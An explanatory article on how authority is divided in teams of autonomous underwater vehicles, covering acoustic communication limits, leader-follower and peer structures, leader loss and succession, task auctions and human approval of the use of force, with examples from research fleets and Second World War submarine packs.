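# Who decides in an underwater vehicle team: leaders, peers and human approval

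## What does it mean to be in charge of an underwater vehicle team?

An underwater vehicle is an uncrewed submersible that steers itself. Engineers mostly call it an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV), while navies prefer uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV). These machines map the seabed, inspect pipelines, monitor the ocean and, increasingly, work for navies. One vehicle senses little of the sea around it, so operators often send several that share the work. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses "swarm" for any group of robots, in theory as few as two, that coordinate their actions toward a common goal. For groups that small, "team" is the plainer word.

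Because seawater blocks radio, the people who send out a team of underwater vehicles usually can't watch it or change its orders, as the pilot of an aerial drone usually can. The team spends hours or days unable to exchange messages with any person, though the vehicles may still receive messages from one another. The vehicles therefore have to make some decisions themselves.

Armed versions are only beginning to appear. Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told O'Connor (*Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, 2026) that the United States has no major operational programme for large underwater vehicles. He also said there is no real way to know whether the ones China has shown are operational. But in September 2026 a Royal Navy vehicle fired an exercise torpedo off Scotland (Allison, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, 2026).

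### Four vehicles at hour 9

In this invented example, four vehicles, A, B, C and D, search a 10 km by 10 km square of sea for submarines. They communicate with shore every 12 hours. Only D carries a weapon. Before launch, a person approved three tasks: search, classify (work out what a contact is) and track (follow a contact and keep its position up to date). A "contact" here is anything sonar has picked up, identified or not.

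At hour 9, B hears a contact 2 km outside the square.

The next exchange with shore is three hours away. A submarine moving at only 5 knots would cover about 28 km in that time, so a team that waits for instructions will probably lose it. Someone or something has to decide whether B follows, whether the others help, and what D does meanwhile. "Authority" over these decisions can mean at least three different powers.

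### Assigning tasks, changing the plan, permitting force

The power to assign tasks covers deciding which vehicle does which of the approved jobs. If B had heard its contact inside the square, sending C to classify it while B kept searching would have required only that power.

Changing the plan means altering what the team is doing, or where, or what it is aiming at. Following the contact out of the square is a change of this kind. Tracking is an approved task, but the approval covered a particular piece of sea. When the team makes such a change by itself, the word for it is re-tasking. (Strictly, re-tasking also covers a reshuffle of jobs inside the plan, which is one reason arguments about it get muddled.)

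Permitting force means deciding that a weapon may strike this contact. Nobody gave the team that permission, and its tasks of searching for, classifying and tracking contacts do not include attacking them.

Military practice already divides authority in roughly this way. The joint glossary of NATO, the European Union and the United Nations, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite, distinguishes a commander who may assign missions and reassign forces from one who may only assign tasks for a mission set by a higher authority. This is close to the distinction between changing the plan and assigning tasks. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015), an essay by a former US Army Ranger on the military use of robot groups, proposes dividing the human work by function when it is too much for one person: one controller monitors the health of the vehicles, another sets the goals, and a third approves high-risk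 actions such as the use of force. This division also shows that one person can set a team's goals while another decides whether it may fire.

The powers can also be split between people and machines, with a person permitting force and the machines assigning the task. In one arrangement that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe, a human operator picks the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to engage it. The swarm then selects which of its units should attack, based on factors such as proximity and payload.

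In the four-vehicle team, that arrangement leaves the vehicles very little to decide, since only D can fire. They can still decide where D goes. Sending D to track the contact is an approved task and needs no permission to attack, yet it brings the only weapon closer to a possible target. Any step that brings an attack nearer, from classifying a contact to taking position and firing, is an engagement-related action. The three powers are easy to separate in theory, but much of the difficulty with real teams arises because assigning an ordinary task can complete some of the steps of an attack.

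People can keep these powers in two basic ways. With plan approval, a person approves the whole mission, including its tasks and limits, before the vehicles act. With act approval, a person approves one action by one vehicle, such as a weapon launch. Act approval requires a working link at the time of the action, which the team doesn't have at hour 9.

### What officers mean by command and control

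Ekelhof and Persi Paoli define the military terms "command" and "control" in ways they regard as broadly recognised. Command is the authority vested in an individual of the armed forces to direct, coordinate and control military forces. Control is the authority a commander exercises over part of what subordinate organisations do, and it carries responsibility for implementing orders. More loosely, command means deciding what should happen, while control means passing those decisions on, organising the work, watching the outcome and reporting it to the commander, who then decides again.

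By this definition, command belongs to an individual in the armed forces, so a lead vehicle can't hold it, however many tasks it hands out. A submarine captain who is out of touch with headquarters also makes decisions alone, but the captain is a person, so a navy can give them command. Control depends on feedback. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that without two-way communication no one could pass on commands and control would be impossible, and they mention underwater systems as a case where communication may not be available at all. Taken literally, this means the officer on shore keeps command of the four vehicles for all 12 hours but has control of them only around the moments of contact.

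That reading is a little too strict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also count limits on time and space as a form of control, since they restrict what a swarm can do even when nobody is steering it. In their example, when the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their own paths in flight, so the planners had to get used to specifying a box instead. The 10 km square is the same kind of box. It is one of the mission limits, which are the bounds written into an approval: area, time, permitted tasks, permitted targets and number of attacks.

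Between contacts, the swarm itself could be said to exercise tactical control over its own elements, as Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest. Tactical control means the detailed local direction of movements needed to carry out an assigned task. This description is reasonable as long as nobody takes it to mean that the swarm has authority to change the assignment. That mistake is easy to make because engineers and officers use the same words differently. In robotics, "command" tends to mean whatever instructions people put in, and "control" the algorithms that carry them out. An engineer who calls a team's control decentralised is describing which machine sends instructions to which, but an officer may hear a statement about who is responsible.

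### How little the acoustic link carries

The gaps in contact come from physics. Under water, radio at a frequency of about 10 kHz reaches a few metres, and blue-green light reaches no more than about 100 m, depending on how clear the water is (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025, *Underwater acoustic communications*). Radio at much lower frequencies goes further, but it needs large antennas and a lot of power and carries very little data (Alshawabka, Enhos and colleagues, 2026, *Toward AI-enabled autonomous underwater acoustic networking*). That leaves acoustic links, which send data through water as sound and can span tens or even hundreds of kilometres.

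Acoustic links between underwater vehicles have long delays and low data rates. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so a message takes about 2.3 seconds to cross 3.5 km and 9.4 seconds to go from one corner of the 10 km square to the opposite one. The usable bandwidth, the span of frequencies available to a signal, shrinks with distance. Alshawabka and colleagues give a few tens of kilohertz at 0.1 to 1 km, around 10 kHz at 1 to 10 km, and only a few kilohertz at 10 to 100 km. Li and colleagues give a data rate of a few kilobits per second over 10 km.

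Working fleets may get much lower data rates. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes a small research fleet built at Brigham Young University and run in lakes and reservoirs in Utah. Its acoustic link sends 30 bytes every 4 seconds. One status report, with a vehicle's position, orientation, depth and a few status flags, takes 28 of those bytes. A revised plan of 3,000 bytes, about a page of plain text, would need 100 packets and take nearly seven minutes if every packet arrived. Sending a separate plan to each of three vehicles would take 20 minutes. A link of 3 kilobits per second would carry the same page in 8 seconds, so the delay is due to this low-cost fleet and its modems rather than to the sea in general. Still, when one status report nearly fills a packet, a vehicle has no room to explain why it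 wants to do something, and a person asked to approve the action would want to know the reason.

Some packets also never arrive. Sound bounces off the surface and the bottom, so the receiver picks up overlapping echoes. The moving surface makes the signal fade unpredictably, and a drifting vehicle can pass in and out of zones that the sound hardly reaches. Li and colleagues warn that communication rules which ignore such delays and outages "often fail catastrophically". The Utah fleet is a milder example. Its lead vehicle asks each of two followers in turn for a status report and moves on if no answer comes within four seconds. That works in a reservoir. In open sea, the leader would treat a healthy follower more than 3 km away as silent, because sound takes over four seconds to travel there and back.

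In the same fleet, human control was very limited even while a link existed. An operator could monitor each vehicle's status through a fixed acoustic beacon, but the only order they could send was to abort the mission, so they could not assign a task or change the plan. Durrant and colleagues planned to add other orders, such as surfacing and loitering. The lead vehicle led mainly by deciding whose turn it was to transmit.

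*Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes how low data rates and long delays keep team members from sharing one picture of the situation, so any method of coordination has to cope with late, partial and interrupted updates. If B's report of a contact reaches A but not C, A and C are working from different information. A split team is one that has broken into groups that can't hear each other and may decide differently.

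### Silence as a choice

A submerged vehicle may also leave a working link unused. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems*. Active sonar sends out a pulse and measures the echo, which gives the range to a target, but distant receivers can detect the pulse. Passive sonar only listens, so it doesn't reveal the vehicle, but it usually gives only a bearing, the direction a sound comes from. To turn bearings into a position, vehicles in different places have to compare them by sending messages that others may overhear.

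The submarine being hunted may also be listening. *Adaptive AUV Hunting Policy with Covert Communication via Diffusion Model* (2025) models a target that measures the sound power reaching it and runs a statistical test to judge whether the vehicles hunting it are communicating. The hunters try to keep the target making errors, either false alarms or missed messages. *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection* (2025) reviews the usual ways of hiding messages, including spreading the signal over a wide band until it resembles background noise and transmitting so quietly that the listener can't tell a message from chance fluctuation. Quieter messages are also harder for teammates to receive, so the team has to trade concealment against coordination.

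Zhang and colleagues propose that each vehicle learn when a message is worth the risk of being detected, taking into account how much the information would help the team and whether it would arrive. The messages include observations, such as a bearing, and intentions, such as where a vehicle means to go or which target it has taken on. If vehicles withhold their intentions, their teammates have to guess who is doing what. Both this work and the hunting paper rely on mathematical models of the listener, so neither shows how often a real submarine crew would notice the messages.

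The four vehicles need to stay silent just when they have the most reason to communicate. Before hour 9, there was no known listener and little to decide. Now B has a contact and could use a second bearing from A, but asking for it might alert a submarine. Calling shore early carries the same risk. A person can decide before launch whether the team may break silence, and for what, and that decision partly determines which questions will ever reach a person.

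### Four ways to organise the deciding

Scharre lists four models for commanding a swarm, running from the most centralised to the least:

- Central control: the vehicles send information to one planner, which gives each of them its task.
- Hierarchical control: "squad" level agents control the individual vehicles, and higher-level controllers control the squads.
- Consensus: the vehicles communicate with one another and converge on an answer by voting or by auction.
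- Emergent coordination: each vehicle reacts to the others, much as birds do in a flock, and order arises without anyone proposing it.

Scharre expects central and hierarchical planning to reach a good plan sooner but to need more bandwidth, because data must flow to the planner and instructions must flow back. Detailed central plans can also be brittle when events move fast. Consensus can work over low-bandwidth links, though it may take several rounds to converge on the best answer. Emergent coordination can work without direct messages, leaving an enemy no messages to jam, and it has no central controller to capture or destroy. However, people may find it harder to predict what a fully decentralised swarm will do.

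Scharre also credits decentralised swarms with quicker reactions, but the two claims about speed concern different tasks. A central planner may be faster at finding a good division of labour for the whole group, while a vehicle that needs no permission is faster at responding to something nearby. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider the time between a human command and the swarm acting on it. They expect central and hierarchical designs to be slower there, because a robot controller has to translate each command and pass it along. Neither work includes measurements to support these claims. They are sensible expectations about robot swarms in general, and the point about bandwidth probably deserves more weight under water than it gets in either work.

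Three of Scharre's models correspond to structures that underwater engineers build. Central control, with the planner aboard one of the vehicles, gives a leader-follower team, in which one vehicle assigns tasks or sets the course and the others comply. Hierarchical control gives a hierarchical team, with two or more levels of leader, each deciding for the level below. Consensus gives a peer-to-peer team, in which vehicles divide tasks by exchanging bids or opinions and no single vehicle makes the final decision. Emergent coordination fits less neatly, because it has no leader, like a peer-to-peer team, but the vehicles exchange no messages. It is perhaps best seen as the coordination that remains in any team when communication stops.

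A team can use different structures for different tasks. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect mixtures, such as a swarm that shares data by consensus but follows a leader when choosing its route. Scharre would like swarms to change structure as circumstances change, using bandwidth when they have it and deciding locally when they don't. A team may therefore have no single leader, so it helps to ask separately who assigns tasks, who may change the plan and who permits force.

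At hour 9, the team's response to B's contact depends on its structure. If A leads, B has to report the contact and A decides whether any vehicle leaves the square, assuming that B can reach A and that the message is worth the risk. In a hierarchical team, A might direct B and C, while C directs D. A could then send C after the contact, and C would decide where the weapon goes. That decision would be one step further from anything a person approved. Peers would bid for the job, and D might bid lowest simply because it is closest. With emergent coordination, B might turn toward the sound and C might move to fill the gap, which would change the team's plan without any vehicle having decided to change it.

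None of these structures includes permission to fire. They differ in which vehicle can send D toward the contact. At 1.5 metres per second, D would cover 16 km before hour 12, enough to get from anywhere in the square to the spot where B heard the contact.

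## How does a team with a leader decide, and what happens when the leader is lost?

Engineers use the word "leader" for a vehicle that sets the course, controls which vehicles may transmit, or assigns tasks. Many lead vehicles do only one of these jobs. Only a leader that assigns tasks has authority over the mission, so if A leads the four-vehicle team but only sets the course, it can't send D toward the contact. What a team loses with its leader therefore depends on which job the leader had.

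### What the lead vehicle controls

A leader can set the team's course without sending messages. *Robust Formation Control for Multiple Underwater Vehicles* (Bechlioulis, Giagkas and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that gives the planned track only to the lead vehicle. Each follower senses where its neighbours are and keeps a fixed distance from them, close enough to stay within sensing range and far enough to avoid collisions. These distances must hold the formation's shape rigid, as struts do in a frame. In three dimensions that takes at least 3m − 6 distances for m vehicles, so four vehicles need at least six and five need at least nine. The method worked in a simulation of five vehicles scanning the seabed.

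This leader makes no decisions about the mission, because a person made them by writing the track. Its failure can still do a lot of harm, since the followers have no copy of the track and will stay in formation with the leader even if it goes off course. The simulated swarm in *Hierarchical Model for an AUV Swarm with a Leader* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same weakness, because only the leader carries the full navigation information. The other vehicles follow in layers based on the distances between vehicles, not on rank.

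The lead vehicle in the Utah research fleet controls which vehicles may transmit, but it can't direct where its followers go. Each vehicle steers by waypoints that people load into its own mission planner.

In *Cooperative Target Detection with AUVs* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), another simulation, a lead vehicle assigns the tasks. A shore station specifies an area to explore, and the lead vehicle picks which of the others will go.

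At hour 9, A can send D alone to the contact only if it assigns tasks. If A only sets the course, it has to lead the whole formation there to get D to the contact. If A only controls transmissions, it can delay B's report but can't act on it.

### How long a polling round takes

In the Utah fleet, Durrant and colleagues used a modified BlueROV, a small commercial underwater robot, as the leader and two of their own vehicles as followers. The leader has to spend time checking on the followers. It polls them in turn, waits up to four seconds for each status report, and starts again after the last one. Taking turns keeps two vehicles from transmitting at once and garbling each other's messages. The operator's abort order goes through a separate beacon that doesn't depend on the leader, so it should still work if the leader fails. However, an abort sent in the middle of a round might collide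 with a status report, so the operator may need to send it more than once.

With n followers and a wait of w seconds for each, a round takes at most n × w seconds. If the wait is 4 seconds, a round takes up to 8 seconds with two followers and up to 40 with ten. But 4 seconds is too short for followers more than 3 km away. To hear from a follower at distance d, the leader has to wait at least 2d/c, where c is the speed of sound, plus the time both vehicles need to transmit. Sound takes about 19 seconds to make the round trip between opposite corners of the 10 km square, so the wait is about 23 seconds if the transmissions take 4.

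| Followers | Longest round, 4-second wait | Longest round, 23-second wait | Distance a vehicle covers in the longer round, at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 s | 46 s | 70 m |
| 3 | 12 s | 69 s | 100 m |
| 10 | 40 s | 3 min 50 s | 350 m |
| 30 | 2 min | 11 min 30 s | 1 km |

Rounds are shorter when followers are close and answer quickly. But lost messages make the leader's information older than shown in the table. If three polls in ten fail, the leader needs 1.4 rounds on average to get a report from a given follower.

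So polling suits three or four vehicles and becomes awkward at thirty. Scheduling is faster, because vehicles that know their sending times don't have to wait for a question. *CM-MAC* (2026), a scheduling method for large underwater swarms, calculates how far apart two sending times must be for the messages never to collide at any receiver. The gap is the time sound takes to travel between the two senders, plus the length of the first message, plus a margin for movement. For two vehicles 3 km apart with half-second messages, the gap is about 2.5 seconds, including less than a hundredth of a second for movement at these speeds. Polling over the same distance takes about 5 seconds, because the question has to travel out before the answer can come back.

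*CM-MAC* also divides the work between two levels. A first-level head assigns sending times to the vehicles in its range, and each of those assigns times to the vehicles around it. In simulation, this carried more data and updated every vehicle's information sooner than using fixed time slots or letting vehicles transmit without a schedule. The simulation left out messages lost to a poor channel, a serious omission for anyone planning to use the design at sea. The heads schedule messages but do not assign tasks, so the two levels do not form a chain of command.

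### Ranks among vehicles

A hierarchical team needs a chain of command. The 2025 design by Zhang and colleagues is a small example, with a shore station above two levels of vehicle.

| Level | What it decides | What it reports upward | What it can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shore station | The area to explore | Nothing | – |
| Central vehicle | Which vehicles take part | Results, in a working system | The area |
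| Chosen vehicles | Their own paths, speed and transmission power | Sonar data, position, remaining energy | The area, or who takes part |

The restrictions in the last column hold because the software has no action that would break them. The central vehicle can only choose whether to include each vehicle, which still allows 1,023 different teams from ten vehicles. A learning algorithm finds good teams by trial and error in simulation. It scores each choice on how much of the area the team covers, how long the task takes and how well the chosen vehicles perform, including how well they avoid an eavesdropper. The score would not distinguish an armed vehicle from an unarmed one, so a central vehicle trained this way would send D whenever D was close and well charged. The design is meant for exploration, and a navy that borrowed it would have to add this distinction.

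The central vehicle in this simulation always knows every vehicle's position and remaining energy. At sea it would have to collect that information, and the polling table gives some idea of how old the information would be. In the closely related *Joint Optimization of Cooperation Efficiency and Communication Covertness for Target Detection*, the central vehicle receives its tasks from the base station before it dives and passes instructions to the others by acoustic link. It then delegates work that a person defined earlier, possibly under different circumstances.

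*Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) describes a three-level design, though for aircraft and only in theory. A "swarm executive" at the top chooses the strategy every 1 to 10 seconds, group commanders coordinate their vehicles every 0.1 to 1 second, and each aircraft adjusts its own flying within 50 milliseconds. Learning can't alter certain safety responses, such as avoiding collisions and staying inside a set area. Tasks from the operator take priority over tasks that the swarm finds for itself, but the swarm's own tasks still go ahead without anyone's approval if there are vehicles to spare.

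Deciding at intervals of seconds is practical over radio. Underwater, a single exchange across the 10 km square takes longer than the executive's whole cycle, so the system would have to leave more decisions to the lower levels or have the top level decide much less often.

### Two older systems called hierarchical

Two well-known underwater systems have "hierarchical" in their descriptions and contain no ranks among vehicles at all.

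The first, STARFISH, comes from the National University of Singapore. In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Command and Control System for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, Tan and Chitre modelled its software on a submarine crew. A Captain program runs the mission, a Safety Officer checks for faults and keeps the vehicle inside the operator's boundary, a Navigator plans the path and a Pilot steers. All four programs run inside one vehicle. When a new stretch of the mission begins, the Captain queries a pool of planning programs to find which can handle it, then selects one using a priority table. If none responds, it aborts.

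In August 2012 the researchers tested a single vehicle off Tuas, Singapore. It surveyed the water near a power plant's cooling outlet in a back-and-forth pattern and kept close to its track despite shifting currents. In a second run, a program simulated the detection of a target partway through the survey. The vehicle's software interrupted the survey, planned a new path, and took the vehicle past the target again and then on to the end point. The vehicle had changed its own task, though on a small scale and inside a boundary that a person had set. For teams, the paper describes a simulation in which a vehicle with good navigation moves to help another fix its position, and neither vehicle's Captain commands the other.

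MIT's *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks* (Schneider and Schmidt, 2010) uses "hierarchy" in yet another sense, to mean a tree of settings files. A change near the top reaches every vehicle below it, so nobody has to edit each vehicle's settings by hand. One person on a ship or on shore commanded the whole group.

Schneider and Schmidt developed the system over six sea trials in 2008 and 2009. In January 2008, off Italy, two robotic kayaks trailed an underwater vehicle and relayed its messages to the operator, because sound carries more reliably over short, nearly vertical paths. That summer, south of Elba, a trial with three underwater vehicles and three kayaks tested how well different kinds of craft could detect a target together. In water about 100 m deep, fast transmissions got through over distances of up to 1.6 km. In spring 2009, near Panama City,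 Florida, two Bluefin 21 vehicles circled mine-like objects on the seabed while keeping a constant angle between them. The operator ordered the manoeuvre, and the vehicles coordinated it through their status messages, with neither in charge.

The message sizes are useful to anyone designing a leader. A full command to an underwater vehicle took 31 bytes, one more than a Utah packet holds. So even a very slow link can carry an order in about one packet. Reporting upward is harder, because there is always more to report than the link can carry. Schneider and Schmidt dealt with this by letting each type of message gain priority while it waits:

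P = V × (t − τ) / L

Here V is the importance of that type of message, t − τ is the time since the vehicle last sent one, and L is how long such a message stays useful. Suppose track reports have V = 10 and L = 100 seconds, status reports have V = 2 and L = 200 seconds, and the vehicle may send every 20 seconds. A track report reaches a priority of 2 after 20 seconds, and a status report after 200 seconds. The operator then gets roughly one status report for every ten track reports, which is enough to know that the vehicle is still healthy while it follows something.

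This arrangement keeps a person in command as long as messages get through. Another way is to send orders only when the vehicles surface. *Synchronous-Clock Range-Angle Relative Acoustic Navigation* (2021) describes deployments in which vehicles uploaded their data at the surface and a central command sent them new courses. According to the paper, this mainly suits vehicles that travel far and for long periods, such as gliders, or those with expensive navigation equipment. It is too slow for following a submarine, which can move away before the vehicles next surface.

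### Gone, or only quiet?

Before a team can replace its leader, some vehicle has to notice that the leader has gone. Much of the research does not address this problem. *Improving Robustness and Deployability in Distributed MPC Formation Control* (2024) points out that two of the leader-follower designs it reviews assume that every message arrives. If that were true, silence from the leader would mean it had failed, but under water the cause may also be an echo, a layer of warm water, a failed modem or the leader's choice not to transmit.

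Suppose A polls B every 12 seconds and three in ten polls go missing at random. Over 12 hours, A sends 3,600 polls. If B declares A lost after three misses in a row, it will raise about 70 false alarms. Waiting for ten misses in a row, which takes two minutes, makes even one false alarm unlikely over the 12 hours.

Messages go missing in long runs, not at random. In the Florida trial, in water about 20 m deep, Schneider and Schmidt saw communication fail for tens of minutes at a time, especially beyond several hundred metres. To allow for such gaps, a team might have to wait an hour before replacing a silent leader. In that time a vehicle at 1.5 metres per second covers 5.4 km and a submarine at 5 knots covers more than 9 km. There is probably no good length for the wait, because a short one leads the team to replace a leader that is still working and a long one leaves it without a leader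 while the contact gets away.

Deliberate silence makes the loss of a leader harder to detect. If A stops transmitting because a submarine may be listening, the others can't tell whether it is silent on purpose or lost. The mission planner can reduce the problem by setting times at which a working leader must transmit, but this gives a listener a pattern to find.

### Choosing the next leader

The simplest way to replace a lost leader is a fixed order of succession. If A is lost, B leads, then C, then D. Every vehicle carries the list, so they don't have to negotiate. *CM-MAC* does something similar for its schedule. When the controlling vehicle works out that another vehicle will be out of range at its sending time, it announces the change and a head named in advance takes over.

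A fixed order also lets a person see who might lead. The four vehicles can leave fifteen combinations of survivors. With the order A, B, C, D, A leads in eight of these, B in four, C in two, and D in one, when it is the only survivor. Putting the armed vehicle last therefore keeps it from directing any other vehicle. But a fixed order can't adjust to events. For example, B may be next in line with almost no battery left.

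An election can take account of that. In the "bully" algorithm, which Hector Garcia-Molina published in 1982 for networked computers, a machine that suspects the leader has failed asks every machine ranked above it. If none answers in time, it declares itself leader. Underwater vehicles could rank themselves by battery level or by how many teammates they can hear. That would probably give the team a better leader, but it costs messages, and the person who approved the mission no longer knows who will be handing out tasks. It might be D. (Bidding for individual tasks is a different process and needs no leader.)

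Both methods deal with a dead leader much better than with a live one that nobody can hear. If A is healthy but out of range, it goes on leading while B takes over. Leadership that expires unless renewed is meant to prevent this. Computer scientists call it a lease, and Cary Gray and David Cheriton introduced the idea in 1989 for computers that share files. For the four vehicles it could work as follows:

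1. A asks the others to renew its leadership for 30 minutes, and starts counting when it sends the request.
2. Each vehicle that agrees promises to accept no other leader for 30 minutes, counting from when it hears the request.
3. A may lead only if three of the four vehicles agree, including A itself.
4. If A can't renew in time, it stops leading.

Because sound takes time to travel, A's lease runs out slightly before the others' promises do, provided their clocks keep nearly the same time. Any two groups of three drawn from four vehicles share at least two members, so no rival can collect three votes while A's lease still runs, and the team never has two leaders.

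But the team may often have no leader. If it splits into two pairs, neither pair has the three votes needed to choose one. If two vehicles sink, the remaining two can never choose a leader again, even if communication between them is perfect. Renewing the lease also makes noise, since a request every ten minutes with three replies comes to 288 transmissions in 12 hours. If A falls silent to hide from a submarine, its lease runs out during the hunt, when a leader may be most useful.

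### Two leaders in one team

Some designs allow rival leaders. In Bychkov's architecture, each subgroup that loses contact with the rest elects its own executive, which keeps every group working. This makes sense when the task is finding survivors, because two groups that search the same hillside waste some time but do no harm.

At hour 9 a split could do more harm. Suppose B reports its contact to everyone, and the team then splits into two groups, A and B in one and C and D in the other. A sends B after the contact. C, next in line to lead the other group, also has B's report and sends D. Each leader has made a reasonable decision with the vehicles it can hear, but two vehicles, one of them armed, are now converging on the same contact, and A has no report that D has moved. B may pick up D on sonar and report it as a second contact.

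Rejoining doesn't undo this. In Bychkov's swarm, each group keeps a copy of the task list, and the copies are merged when the groups meet again. Merging can reveal that two groups took on the same job, but it can't put D back where it was or settle which leader's changes should stand.

A safer rule might separate two powers that leaders tend to hold together. Any group, however small, could reassign approved tasks among its own vehicles, but only a group with a majority could change the plan. A pair cut off from the rest would carry on inside the square and lose the contact if the contact left the square. Whoever plans the mission has to decide whether that loss is acceptable, and for an armed team it often will be. Under this rule, C could still send D after a contact inside the square, because that wouldn't change the plan. Only a specific limit on D would prevent that.

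### What the successor inherits

When B takes over from A, it may also inherit the permission a person gave to A, depending on what that person approved. If they approved search, classify and track for the whole team inside the square, B has as much authority to assign those tasks as A had. The approval applies to the plan, so it doesn't much matter which vehicle assigns the work.

Permission based on something particular to A, however, should lapse when A is lost, unless the person extended it to B by name. For example, the person might have let A follow a contact up to 3 km outside the square because A had the best sonar and the best chance of telling a submarine from a whale. B has worse sonar and is less likely to tell them apart, so the reason for the permission doesn't apply to B.

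A new leader may also act on outdated orders. Suppose the person on shore withdraws permission to track, but A fails before passing this on. B then takes over with the earlier orders, which still include the permission. Numbering the approvals would help only if B received a message showing that a newer one existed. Sending orders directly from shore to every vehicle would mostly solve this problem, but it would require more time near the surface and more messages.

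Permissions limited to a set number of uses are the most dangerous for a new leader to inherit. If a person allowed one attack and the team splits, two leaders may each have a record showing one attack left. Keeping the count on the armed vehicle avoids this if the team has only one, but with two armed vehicles the person would have to name the one that may fire.

An engineer could build these distinctions into a successor's software, but choosing a good leader doesn't put them there. Bychkov's architecture provides for electing an executive but leaves for future work any check on compliance with rules of engagement, the orders that govern when military forces may use force. A team could therefore have a validly chosen leader that lacks permission for the action it plans.

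### When the controlling ship is lost

Navies have begun to face the same question about teams led by a crewed ship. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reported that in October 2026 the USS Theodore Roosevelt's carrier strike group became the first to deploy with an uncrewed surface vessel. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao called it a force multiplier. The Navy did not say which vessel it was or what it carried. A month later, Shephard asked in *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* what happens to the drones if the ship controlling them is lost.

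The Navy's general position is that uncrewed craft don't change who is in charge. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who directs its surface warfare division, expects commanding officers to remain accountable for the proper use of all their systems, including uncrewed ones, according to Defense One's *Why the US can’t copy Ukraine’s robot navy* (2026). This settles who is in charge while the officer is alive and in contact. If the ship sinks, another officer can take command, but the uncrewed craft also has to accept orders from that officer's console.

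Losing the controller looks manageable for surface vessels. According to Lawfare, the Navy tested several ways of controlling four prototype vessels in the Pacific in late 2023, from a centre in Port Hueneme, California, and from another ship. A second controller can therefore be in place before the first is lost. It would need a working radio link and some way to prove its identity, since an enemy able to sink the controlling ship might also try to impersonate its replacement.

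An underwater team would find out much later that it had lost its leader. If its mother ship sank at hour 2, the four vehicles would keep following the ship's orders until hour 12, when they would call and get no answer. They would learn very little from the silence. A standby ship or shore station could take the call if the planners had arranged it. Otherwise, the team would have only its mission limits and whatever instructions it had received for a missed contact.

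### Submarine packs in the Second World War

The German navy tried leading groups of crewed submarines first from within the group and then from shore. In October 1939 Werner Hartmann, aboard U-37, was assigned to direct a group of submarines against convoys. The attempt went poorly, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine force, concluded that he could direct the boats himself by radio from shore.

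In Dönitz's system, the first submarine to find a convoy reported it and tried to keep following, while headquarters sent others to join. Once they arrived, each captain attacked independently. In October 1940, U-48 found convoy SC 7, sank two ships and then lost contact after escorts and an aircraft forced it to dive. Headquarters placed other boats across the convoy's likely route, and they found it again. SC 7 lost 20 of its 35 ships. The pack still had its leader after losing the boat in contact, because the leader was on land, receiving reports from the whole ocean.

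Central direction gathered scattered submarines very effectively, but it required the boats to transmit to headquarters, and the Allies used these transmissions to locate many of them. Allied ships took bearings on the signals. For long periods, Allied codebreakers also read many of the messages, which let convoys steer around the waiting packs.

The US Navy put the leader at sea. Its packs in the Pacific, officially "coordinated attack groups", usually had three submarines. Charles Momsen led the first from the submarine Cero in autumn 1943, with Shad and Grayback. Headquarters could still broadcast intelligence to the boats, which could receive it without revealing their positions. They talked to each other in brief messages over short-range radio, which reduced their risk of detection. But the leader saw little beyond the reach of the three submarines and lost contact when boats dived.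 The leader also couldn't summon a dozen more from across the ocean, as Dönitz could.

In October 1944 such a group lost its leader, Edward Blakely, who was directing Seadragon and Blackfish from the submarine Shark in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. On 24 October Shark reported to Seadragon that it was about to attack a ship, and nobody heard from Shark again. Seadragon sank three merchant ships the same day. Its captain could fire without Blakely's permission because every captain in the group already had that authority when he left port.

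## How does a team of peers decide without a leader?

A peer-to-peer team usually divides tasks by auction. Each vehicle calculates how much the team would gain if it took a task and sends that number to the others as a bid. The highest bidder takes the task. People write the formula for calculating bids before launch.

### An auction at hour 9

Suppose the four vehicles are peers. B has heard its contact and stays where it is to keep listening, so it offers the others a "close and classify" task. The mission's planners gave this task a value of 10, less 1 for every kilometre a vehicle must travel. They gave a search leg, one straight run of the ordinary search, a value of 5. A is 6 km from the contact, C is 3 km away, and D, which is searching along the edge of the square, is 2 km away.

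The task is worth 4 to A, less than another search leg, so A keeps searching. C bids 7 and D bids 8, so D wins and heads for the contact.

Each vehicle did a subtraction, and D went to the contact because it was nearest. D is armed, but no one chose to send an armed vehicle. With D on the contact and A and C searching, those three score 8 + 5 + 5 = 18 points. Sending C instead would have kept the weapon away from the contact and lowered the total by one point, to 17. The formula has no term for weapons, so the calculation did not include that tradeoff.

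The auction also doesn't determine whether any vehicle should leave the square, because bidding only assigns tasks that a vehicle has already offered. In this team, any vehicle whose software lets it put new tasks up for bids can change the plan by offering a task outside the square. If all four can do this, all four can re-task the team, unless the software first checks each new task against the mission limits.

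### Bidding without an auctioneer

In the contract net, which Reid Smith published in 1980, the machine that offers a task collects the bids and picks the winner. B would then be a leader for this one task and would have a leader's weakness, because if B goes silent after the bids arrive, D never gets the message that it has won.

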